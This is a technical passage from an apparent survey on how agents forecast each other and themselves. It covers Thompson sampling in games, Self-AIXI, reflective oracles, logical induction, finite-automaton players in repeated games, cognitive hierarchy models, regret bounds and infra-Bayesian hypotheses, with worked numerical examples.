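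Each agent may still act optimally given its beliefs. Suppose each is nearly certain that any departure from its current policy would bring a reward of 0 forever. Then neither departs, so neither learns that it is wrong. Their forecasts of what will happen become accurate, and the true environment has positive weight in both priors, but play never approaches an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling can correct such beliefs by adding exploration. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and follows the optimal policy for that environment until the remaining rewards count for at most a fraction ε of what they did at the draw. It then updates its weights and draws again. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before and ε is 0.1, it follows the policy for 22 steps. The agent reduces ε towards zero over time, so it follows later draws for longer.

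In the example, each agent would occasionally draw an environment in which departing from its policy is safe, and would then depart from it. A Thompson sampler is therefore not Bayes-optimal, since it sometimes takes a risk that isn't worth taking given its overall beliefs.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle class, then for every ε above 0, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. This holds for any computable game, including a single long game that never repeats. But because the players learn only about situations that arise, they may still respond badly in situations that play never reaches. For players who know one another's policies, Leike and colleagues prove that an equilibrium covering every situation exists.

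Wyeth and colleagues rework this result for extensive-form games, in which players make many moves and each may see only part of what happens. Players may have different sets of actions, and at the start they need not know that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues also find that Thompson sampling needs a stronger assumption about the prior. Its weights must sum to 1, and a program must be able to calculate them to any accuracy. If the weights sum to less than 1, as in Solomonoff's prior, the agent may try to draw an environment and never obtain one.

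### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans its whole future before every action. Catt and colleagues define an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces most of this planning with a forecast of its own behaviour. It keeps the usual mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies it might be following. It calculates the expected reward of taking each possible action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

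Suppose that ζ initially predicts random presses. The agent then chooses the button that would be best if all its later presses were random. As ζ learns to predict these choices, the agent begins to estimate each button's value on the assumption that its later choices will also be good. Choosing the best button on that assumption amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three as ζ learns to predict the new choices, and so on.

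Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The policy mixture must give weight to Self-AIXI itself, because otherwise the mixture may never learn to predict the agent's choices. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which means that taking the worst possible next action instead of its own may increase the expected gap between its value and the optimal value by a factor of at most 1 + α, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. Then, if one step of planning can improve the agent by less than β, the agent is within β/(1 − γ(1 + α)) of optimal. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 18β.

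The authors also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three and equally well in two. The approximations did not use an oracle, but the comparison does not test whether either agent was among its own hypotheses.

Catt and colleagues left open which policy classes contain Self-AIXI. A mixture can be added to its own class, but the same method does not work for Self-AIXI, because adding it changes ζ, which it uses to choose its actions. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle. A program that uses the oracle can compute ζ's forecasts and compare the values of the actions, so Self-AIXI is in the same class as the policies it considers. Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time.

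Catt and colleagues conjectured that the other assumption holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues reply that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of classes, and Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. So even if an agent predicts itself correctly, we may have no proof that it ends up acting like AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues do prove, without this assumption, that their own planner comes arbitrarily close to the best response to its beliefs as it looks further ahead.

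### Agents inside their own universes

Unlike Self-AIXI, the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues hold joint beliefs about themselves and their environment by assigning weights to whole universes. The following universes describe one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent.

| universe | prior weight | agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0.4 | 2 |
| both defect | 0.4 | 1 |
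| only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0 |
| only the agent defects | 0.1 | 3 |

If the agent cooperates, only the first and third universes remain possible, and the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the agent defects, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.2, and the expected payoff is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. A decoupled agent assigns probability 1/2 to the other agent cooperating, whichever action it takes itself. Its expected payoff is 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects.

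Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a prior links an agent to its environment by comparing each universe's weight with the product of the agent's weight and the environment's weight. For the universe in which both cooperate, the ratio is 0.4/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6, or about 0.68 bits. If this universe is the real one, the limit on total forecasting error falls by the same amount, from 2 bits to about 1.32. Solomonoff's prior always contains such links, because a universe that uses one program for two agents has a shorter description than one that needs two.

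The two kinds of agent differ in their priors. If the prior contains no links, an embedded agent provably acts exactly like a decoupled one. A decoupled agent can also reproduce any embedded agent that plans its whole future, if it is given a single environment with the linked forecasts built in. Cooperation in the example also depends on evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other agent will do. Defenders of causal decision theory would object that the choice doesn't influence the other agent, and would defect.

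The grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet for embedded agents, because the true universe includes the agent's own policy. Changing the prior can change the policy, and so change the truth that the prior must give weight to. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. The first extends the reflective-oracle class from environments to universes. The second uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the forecasts of a single mixture whose programs may query the same oracle.

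If a program might run forever, a reflective oracle may assign the probability of that to any output, whereas the new oracle leaves it unassigned. This brings the new oracle closer to Solomonoff induction, but all agents that use it must share one prior. They can also query it only a limited number of times before each action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

With either oracle, embedded agents learn to predict themselves and one another, and their play approaches what the authors call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. This condition can be very weak. When the agents do not know the payoffs, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs, because each agent may believe that deviating from its policy would be disastrous. The same is true of the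 corresponding equilibrium for decoupled agents, and the authors conclude that both kinds of agent need to explore more.

### Which results need an oracle

The impossibility theorems, the results about Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and the main convergence theorems for learning agents do not involve an oracle. But the convergence theorems assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. With an oracle, a broad class of hypotheses can meet this assumption.

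| result | role of an oracle |
|---|---|
| Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium (Kalai and Lehrer) | none, but the theorem assumes a grain of truth |
| Self-AIXI approaches AIXI (Catt and colleagues) | none, but the theorem assumes that the agent is in its own policy class |
| a class with all computable policies contains its own best responses (Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues) | reflective oracle |
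| Thompson samplers approach best responses in unknown games (Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues) | reflective oracle, which a limit-computable procedure can replace |
| embedded agents are in their own class of universes (Meulemans and colleagues) | reflective oracle or reflective universal inductor |

An agent can use a reflective oracle even in an environment that has none. The class includes every computable environment, whichever reflective oracle the agent uses, so Wyeth and colleagues expect the convergence results to hold in those environments too.

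Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the Thompson-sampling policies built on them are too. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory could lead to practical methods. But these policies, like limit-computable forecasts, are of little help to an agent that has to act by a deadline.

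## Forecasters with limited computing time

A forecaster that has to finish by a deadline can still evaluate a large class of policies if every policy in the class has an earlier deadline.

### A contrarian that runs out of time

Suppose a policy class contains every program that presses a button within 1,000 steps. A forecaster runs each program for 1,000 steps and predicts the button it presses, or "left" if the program hasn't pressed one. Some predictions for slower programs are wrong, but the forecaster is right about every program in the class.

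The contrarian observes x, works out what the forecaster enters for x on observing x, and presses the other button. If it could do this within 1,000 steps, the forecaster would run it to the end and enter the button it presses. This is a contradiction, because the contrarian always presses the other button, so it must need more than 1,000 steps. A faster method of finding the forecast would not help, because the argument shows that no program in the class can behave this way. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the same argument to prove that a sufficiently longer time limit always lets programs solve more problems.

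A forecaster that sees only past presses can use a time limit too. Suppose its candidates are all programs of at most 20 bits that produce a forecast within 1,000 steps. There are about two million, so running them all takes about two billion steps. If the forecaster gives them equal weight, it dominates the class, in the sense that its total error on any record is at most 21 bits more than the best candidate's.

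However, the forecaster is too slow to be one of its own candidates. Putnam's agent, which copies the forecaster to contradict its forecasts, also needs about two billion steps. Against this agent, the forecaster scores at least one bit worse than a perfect forecast every day, forever. If two agents both use this forecaster, neither is among the other's hypotheses, as with two AIXI agents.

Kusum shows that a reflective oracle prevents this kind of loss. Any hypothesis that a program can compute by revising the best predictor's forecasts is still in the predictor's own class, so its total advantage over the predictor is at most the length of the revising program plus a constant. The time-limited mixture lacks this guarantee, because a program must compute the mixture's forecasts before it can revise them.

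In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) describes a similar contest between traders and markets. For any deterministic trading program that always returns an exact position, he constructs a computable sequence of prices on which every purchase or sale loses money. Conversely, for any program that always produces the next price and never leaves it unchanged, some computable trader profits at every step. Which side wins depends on what information each has about the other, who moves first and whether their calculations finish.

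### Prices for sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that takes longer to compute than its traders do. The market assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day. The sentences can describe programs, as in "program 7 presses left on observing program 12", so the market can assign a probability to every entry in the universal machine's table, including the blank ones.

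The market treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. A separate program publishes theorems, for instance all those with proofs of at most n characters by day n. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that each takes at most a fixed polynomial in n, such as n³, steps on day n. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

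If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents a day once the proof appeared. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a theorem states that A or B is true, but the axioms prove neither. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents together cost $5 but are worth at least $10.

This pressure makes market prices reflect patterns long before the market can check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer on each new input. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" tends to $1 as n grows, even if confirming that output takes until day 2^n. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is 7" tends to 10 cents.

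The market handles halting in the same way. If a fast program lists programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to $1. If none of the listed programs halts, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero for every computable f. This does not solve the halting problem, because if the axioms cannot prove that a particular program runs forever, the price of "it eventually halts" tends to a value above zero.

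### How the algorithm sets prices

Traders' orders and prices affect each other, so the algorithm has each trader submit a formula for the size of its order at every possible price. For example, a trader might buy 0.6 − p shares at price p, so it sells when the price is above 60 cents. The formula must be continuous. On day n the algorithm takes three steps.

1. It runs the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders. Each entry on the list pairs a program with a time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day.
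2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, reducing a copy's orders whenever they could exceed its budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds all the orders together. The resulting combined trader can lose at most $2 in total.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders that day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

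Such prices exist. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

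The combined trader's gains over all days therefore total less than $1. If a single trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, one of its copies would contribute a fixed fraction of those profits to the combined trader. The other copies can lose at most $2 together, so the combined trader's gains would eventually exceed $1. No trader on the list can therefore exploit the market.

The proof fails without continuity. If a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, it trades at every price.

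A variant of the time-bounded diagonal argument shows that every logical inductor must be slower than its traders. Suppose a trader could calculate the market's prices in polynomial time. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". The trader calculates the price, then buys a share if the sentence is true or sells one if it is false, gaining at least 50 cents either way. By waiting for a proof to settle each bet before making the next, it could make unlimited profits without ever risking more than $1.

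The market can still price claims about itself. A sentence about tomorrow's price contains the text of the pricing algorithm, and writing that text down doesn't require running the algorithm. The traders can respond to today's prices without calculating them because the algorithm inserts the prices into their formulas.

### A sentence about its own price

The same kind of self-referring sentence can use any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. If p is 0.8, the sentence for day n is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a seller gains 90 cents.

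Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 80 cents. If it were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share at any price below 79 cents, progressively less of a share between 79 and 79.5 cents, and nothing above that. Every sentence it bought would be true, so it would gain more than 20 cents per share. By limiting how many unsettled shares it held, it would make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a similar trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any margin around 80 cents, however small.

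The price cannot stay at exactly 80 cents, because the sentence would be false every day and a trader could profit by repeatedly selling it. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true every day and a trader could profit by buying it. The price therefore keeps moving above and below 80 cents. The proportion of true sentences so far repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80%, and no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern that lets it profit.

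A reflective oracle handles such sentences by answering at random. The logical induction algorithm is deterministic, but the small differences between its prices and 80 cents are unpredictable enough to its traders to serve the same purpose as randomness.

A contrarian program presses left on day n if the market's price for "this program presses left on day n" is below 50 cents, and otherwise presses right. The price tends to 50 cents. Like the forecasts of Foster and Hart's forecaster, these prices may be well calibrated without indicating which button the program will press, though anyone with enough time to run the pricing algorithm can find out.

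### Self-knowledge and self-trust

The self-knowledge theorem concerns claims about the market's current prices. Suppose a polynomial-time program generates one sentence for each day, and each sentence costs 75 cents on its day. The price on day n of "today's sentence costs more than 70 cents" then tends to $1, and the price of "today's sentence costs more than 80 cents" tends to zero. The theorem does not cover cases where the actual price is within a certain margin of the threshold. This margin can shrink towards zero over time, but the prices of the self-referring sentences still fall within it.

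Similar theorems cover future prices. For a sequence of sentences of this kind, the price on day n approaches the market's expectation of the price on a much later day, such as day 2^n. A logical inductor therefore does not keep predicting that its prices will rise. It also treats its later prices as reliable. If a sentence's later price will be above 95 cents, the sentence's probability conditional on that fact is roughly at least 95%.

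This condition has to take effect gradually as the later price crosses the threshold. Otherwise the sentence "my price on day 2^n is below 50 cents" would be a counterexample. If the condition is exactly that the sentence's later price is at least 50 cents, then the sentence is false whenever the condition holds, so its conditional probability should be zero. With a gradual condition, prices just below 50 cents also count to some extent, and the conditional probability is about 50%.

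All these theorems describe what happens in the long run. The market would still be a logical inductor if we replaced its prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the price on any particular day.

It is also impossible for a program to calculate how long one must wait for a theorem's price to come close to $1. Suppose a computable function gave, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price is within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence has a proof, we eventually find it. If not, its price tends to a value below $1, so we eventually see it outside some margin after the day given for that margin. A program could therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for a consistent theory strong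 enough to describe all computations.

The running time is also a problem. The algorithm finds prices by trial and error, and ten sentences have about 10^20 possible lists of prices even if it considers only whole cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They say the algorithm is not meant for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

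A logical inductor also does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that repeatedly make decisions. Each hypothesis in the theory combines advice on what to do with a predicted reward for following it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards predicted. The theory also describes which strategies such agents can settle on when they play games with each other.

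### Reflective oracles with a time limit

No program can replace an unlimited reflective oracle, but *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable version that only has to be right about programs that run for a short time.

Suppose each question comes with a number n, and the oracle must answer correctly if the program in question finishes within a time polynomial in n. A program can get around this limit with a chain of questions. Let M be a program that may run for a very long time, and let A(n) be a program that runs M for n steps. If M finishes, A(n) returns its answer. Otherwise, A(n) asks the oracle what A(2^n) returns and gives the same answer.

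Writing down 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so A(n) always finishes quickly. Starting from n = 10, the chain runs M for up to 10 steps, then 1,024, then about 10^308. If M ever finishes, the oracle must therefore give M's answer to the first question. This would solve the consistent guessing problem, so no program could replace this oracle either.

The remedy is to set one limit for the whole chain. If the first program has a limit of 1,000 steps, the programs it asks about must also finish within 1,000 steps, as must the programs they ask about, and so on. The same limit applies to the length of each question. If a chain breaks either limit, the oracle may give any answer.

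Only finitely many questions fit within the limit, so they form a finite group like those in the earlier section. A program can therefore find consistent answers by calculating a Nash equilibrium. Agents that run the same deterministic program will use the same equilibrium, so they do not need a shared oracle.

A contrarian now fits within the time limit because it can query the oracle for the forecast instead of calculating it. The oracle answers at random, as an unlimited oracle would. To defeat the oracle, the contrarian would have to calculate the oracle's probabilities itself, which the time-bounded diagonal argument shows it cannot do within the limit. The class therefore includes programs that use the oracle's answers but not the program that calculates them.

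Calculating the oracle's answers may take a very long time. There are about 10^30 possible questions of up to 100 bits, and the post gives two reasons to think the answers are hard to compute.

The oracle can search a large number of possibilities with one question. Suppose a program tests a random 20-bit password and returns 1 if the password is correct. If exactly one password works, the program returns 1 with probability about one in a million, and if none works, it never returns 1. Asking the oracle whether this probability is above one in two million reveals whether a correct password exists.

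Programs can also use the oracle to carry out long calculations that need little memory. Each program performs a few steps, then queries the oracle for what a second program would return if it continued from there. The post compares this to people passing a sheet of paper along a line, each doing a little of the work. No single program runs for long, but the whole calculation may take far more steps than the time limit allows.

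These results are less secure than the theorems about logical induction. The post describes them as very preliminary. A commenter thinks the existence proof is not fully rigorous but can probably be repaired, and finds the proof about memory unclear. The post also suggests that the oracle could support a reflective version of AIXItl, a form of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, but does not construct one.

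### Membership, speed and accuracy

The main differences between the three time-limited forecasters are as follows.

| | time-limited mixture | logical inductor | resource-limited reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| can the programs it covers use its forecasts? | no, they would have to calculate them first | yes, traders receive current prices and sentences can refer to them | yes, by asking the oracle |
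| is the forecaster in the class? | no | no, its traders cannot calculate its prices | no, but programs that use its answers are |
| speed | at most the number of programs times their time limit | finishes every day, with no useful running time known | finishes, but may have to solve a game with an enormous number of questions |
| accuracy | within a fixed number of bits of the best program in the class | approximate, and only in the long run | correct from the first question, with random answers at exact ties |

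The oracle's guarantee is the most useful of the three guarantees for an agent that has to press a button by noon, if something else has already calculated the oracle's answers. But it covers only programs that the agent can describe and that stay within the limit. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to claims about any program, including itself, but the probability it gives at noon today may be badly wrong.

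No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved these bounds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The 2025 algorithm of Wyeth and colleagues still approaches an unlimited reflective oracle only in the limit.

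## Restricted policy classes in players, people and trained systems

Most agents that forecast others consider only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, a policy must give an action for each of the 2^100 − 1 possible histories of the other player's moves before a round, so there are 2^(2^100 − 1) policies. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing out this number would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. A smaller class of policies is easier to search, but it may lack good responses to its own members.

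### Machines with a few states

A finite automaton, here called a machine, has a finite number of states. Each state determines an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the other player's action. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) describes several familiar policies in this form. "Always cooperate" needs one state. Tit for tat needs two, one that cooperates and one that defects, and it moves to the state that matches the other player's last action. A policy that answers each defection with three rounds of punishment needs four. When each player has two actions, there are only 128 ways to write down a two-state machine.

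If Ann knows Bob's machine, which has m states, and the game never ends, she needs at most m states to play as well as possible against it. She can always work out which state his machine is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and her own actions. In decision problems of this kind, some best plan takes one fixed action in each state. Ann can carry out that plan with a machine that copies Bob's states and takes the planned action in each.

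Suppose Bob plays tit for tat, with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Ann has four plans.

| when Bob is about to cooperate | when Bob is about to defect | Ann's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 2 |
| cooperate | defect | 2 |
| defect | cooperate | 1.5 |
| defect | defect | 1 |

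The best average is 2, and "always cooperate" achieves it with a single state.

The class of machines with at most m states therefore contains a best response to each of its members. Zhu and Lin (2025) similarly prove, in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, that if a player's opponents look back at most K rounds, some best response also looks back at most K rounds.

Finding a best response is a separate task. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, shows that a program can find one in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. But Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that there may be no machine that finds a best response to every machine, even though each best response is itself a machine. As with bounded-loop programs, a procedure that handles the whole class may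 have to come from outside that class.

### Facing an unknown machine

Ann may need more states if she doesn't know which machine Bob is using. Suppose they play matching pennies, and Ann wins when the coins match. She knows that Bob's machine has at most two states and ignores her coins, so he must show one side forever, alternate between the sides, or show one side once and the other side forever after. If Ann knew which, she could win every round with two states. If she doesn't know, she can use the following machine, which starts in state 1 and loses at most three rounds.

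| state | coin shown | next state if the coins match | next state if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | tails | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | tails | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | heads | 4 | 1 |

If Bob always shows heads, for example, Ann wins in state 1, loses in state 2, moves to state 4 and wins from then on.

Ann's machine needs at least four states. Once it wins every round, it follows only the "coins match" column, so it must go round a loop of states. It needs one loop that shows only heads, one that shows only tails and one that alternates. These loops can't share states, because each state has only one successor after a win. The first two loops need at least one state each, and the alternating loop needs at least two.

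Makarov's *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) applies this argument to machines of any size. A machine that wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state machine needs a separate loop for each repeating pattern of length n, which takes about 2^n states in total. For n = 10, the loops take at least 990 states. Makarov also proves that 2^n times some polynomial in n is enough states, even against machines that react to Ann's coins.

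Ben-Porath's earlier construction, in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991), needs more states but works in every zero-sum game. In matching pennies, the player in effect assumes that Bob is using the first machine on a list and plays the best response to it until a loss refutes the assumption. The player then assumes that Bob is using another machine that fits the record.

Putnam's argument shows that no n-state machine can forecast every other n-state machine. Bob's contrarian machine runs a copy of the forecaster, so it needs only the forecaster's n states.

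Ann gains little from extra states unless she has exponentially more than Bob. Ben-Porath proves that if she has only polynomially more, Bob can hold her to nearly even results by choosing a random pattern of n coins and repeating it. From any one of her states, Ann's machine does much better than even over the next n rounds against only an exponentially small share of the patterns, and these shares still add up to a small total over polynomially many states. Neyman shows that if Ann has at least c^n states, for some c above 2, she can win almost every round as n grows.

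Uncertainty about the opponent can do even more harm when the limit is on memory. Zhu and Lin show that the best response to a mixture of limited-memory policies may need unlimited memory. A player that recalls only the last K rounds can forget the evidence that revealed which opponent it faces, whereas a machine can store that evidence in its state. Uncertainty also makes the best response harder to find. Ben-Porath's *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (1990) shows that no polynomial-time method works in general when the player is uncertain about the opponent, but that one exists if the number of machines the opponent might be using is known in advance.

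### Cooperation between limited players

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players with unlimited states defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect throughout. Limiting the number of states in each player's machine can block this argument. Against tit for tat in a game of T rounds, the only policy that does better than always cooperating is to cooperate T − 1 times and defect in the last round. This takes T states, because tit for tat cooperates in every round and the other player's machine can tell the rounds apart only by its own state. Tit for tat is therefore a best response to itself if both players have at least two states but fewer than T. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* consider machines within these limits.

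Neyman's theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), allows the players' machines many more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits on states lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some equilibrium gives the players average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. The players choose their machines at random in this equilibrium. If the limits are exponential in T, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players.

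Rubinstein reaches a less favourable conclusion about cooperation. His players repeat the game forever, care first about their average payoff, and prefer the machine with fewer states when two machines earn the same. They therefore have a reason to delete any part of a policy that deals with situations that never arise. Suppose both cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Neither ever defects, so neither uses the state that carries out the punishment. Each can drop that state without losing any payoff, but this leaves a machine that always cooperates, so the other player can defect safely. Rubinstein proves that permanent cooperation is impossible if both players must be content with their machines at every stage of the game.

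### People who reason a few steps

People also limit the policies they consider, as Rosemarie Nagel found with a guessing game. In *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing*, many players each choose a number between 0 and 100 at the same time. The player whose number is closest to p times the average wins, where everyone knows p.

Suppose p is 2/3. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to reason this way guesses 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. The guesses approach 0, the equilibrium, where every player forecasts the others correctly.

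In the first round of the experiments in Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), most players guessed numbers far from the equilibrium. Guesses clustered near 50p, 50p² and 50p³, as one would expect from players who reason one, two or three steps. Over later rounds, the guesses moved towards the equilibrium.

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) turn this pattern into a general model. Step 0 players choose at random. A step k player chooses the best response to a population made up entirely of players at steps 0 to k − 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong use a Poisson distribution to spread players over the steps, and find that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. With this average, the model gives the following predictions for p = 2/3.

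| step | share of players | guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 22.3 to 22.8 |

Step 2 players guess 26.7 because they expect two-fifths of the others to guess at random and three-fifths to guess 33.3. With these numbers, the model does not explain a cluster at 14.8, which makes more sense if players think everyone else is exactly one step behind them.

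No player in this model has to forecast an equally sophisticated forecaster, so the calculation always ends. But each player falsely believes there is zero probability of meeting anyone at the same step or higher, so when two step 2 players meet, each is wrong about the other.

People who know how far such players reason can exploit them. The average guess in the table is about 33.5, so the target is about 22.3. Someone who reasons all the way to the equilibrium and guesses 0 misses the target by more than a step 1 player does. In a two-player game such as matching pennies, anyone who knows that an opponent always reasons two steps can reason one step further and work out which side of the coin the opponent will show, unless the opponent is indifferent.

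### Learners that compete with a list of policies

The learning agents in earlier sections need a prior that includes the truth. Another kind of learner is guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best policy on a fixed list, whether or not the list describes the world correctly.

The learner begins with a weight of 1/N on each of N policies. In every round it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and follows that policy's advice. It then finds out how much each policy would have lost in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that policy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best of the N policies. A short proof gives an upper bound on the expected regret.

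1. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, the update multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). This follows from a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.
2. Let L be the learner's expected loss over T rounds. The total weight started at 1, so it is now at most e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
3. If the best policy's total loss is L*, that policy alone has a weight of (1/N)e^(−ηL*), which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

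Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the limit becomes √(T ln N / 2). For 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186, or 0.019 per round. For a million policies, it rises only to about 263.

The argument holds wherever the losses come from. The opponent may know the learner's weights and may itself be learning, and the learner need not be on its own list of policies. But the opponent must not see the learner's random draw before acting, as in Foster and Vohra's calibration result. A contrarian opponent can make a deterministic learner lose all 10,000 rounds, while at least one of "always left" and "always right" loses at most half of them.

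The bound does not cover policies outside the list. Suppose the learner has to press the same button as an opponent who alternates, and the learner's list contains only "always left" and "always right". Each policy loses half the rounds, so the learner can also lose about half and still satisfy the bound, even though a policy that alternates in step with the opponent would lose none.

The bound also doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy. Suppose the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, and its list contains "always cooperate" and "always defect". Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting gives the learner 1 more point than cooperating. The learner's regret towards "always defect" is therefore the number of rounds in which it cooperates. Payoffs here range from 0 to 3, so the bound is three times as large, and over 10,000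 rounds it allows the learner to cooperate at most about 177 times on average. The learner ends up with little more than 1 point a round, although it would have scored 2 by cooperating every time. Regret is calculated from the actions that tit for tat actually took, which were mostly responses to the learner's own defections.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe only some aspects of the world. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives contrarian behaviour and limited computation as reasons an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. She therefore looks for agents that do well when no hypothesis describes the world completely.

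An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution. For a coin, it could be the claim that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent still gives each hypothesis a prior weight, but it values a policy under a hypothesis by the policy's lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

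Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0, while the others may follow no computable rule. Suppose an agent can bet on each bit, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline to bet. An agent using the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" bets on those bits and wins every time. In the worst case, any bet on the other bits loses, so the agent declines to bet on them.

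A Bayesian agent that has learned the same pattern still assigns a definite probability to each of the other bits. If it bets on those bits whenever one value seems even slightly more likely, a world that behaves like Putnam's agent can make it lose all of those bets, which cancels its winnings. Averaging over the distributions in Kosoy's set would not help, because the average is a single distribution with definite predictions.

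The theory also covers worlds that contain a forecaster of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a powerful predictor called Omega lets the agent take one box or two. The second box holds $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the first box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel put both possible predictions in the set and count a false prediction as an unlimited reward.

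| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| agent takes both | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never has to forecast its own choice, because the set contains both predictions and taking the worst case leaves only the accurate one. Kosoy says the theory solves all paradoxes of this kind, then narrows the claim to a very large class of them.

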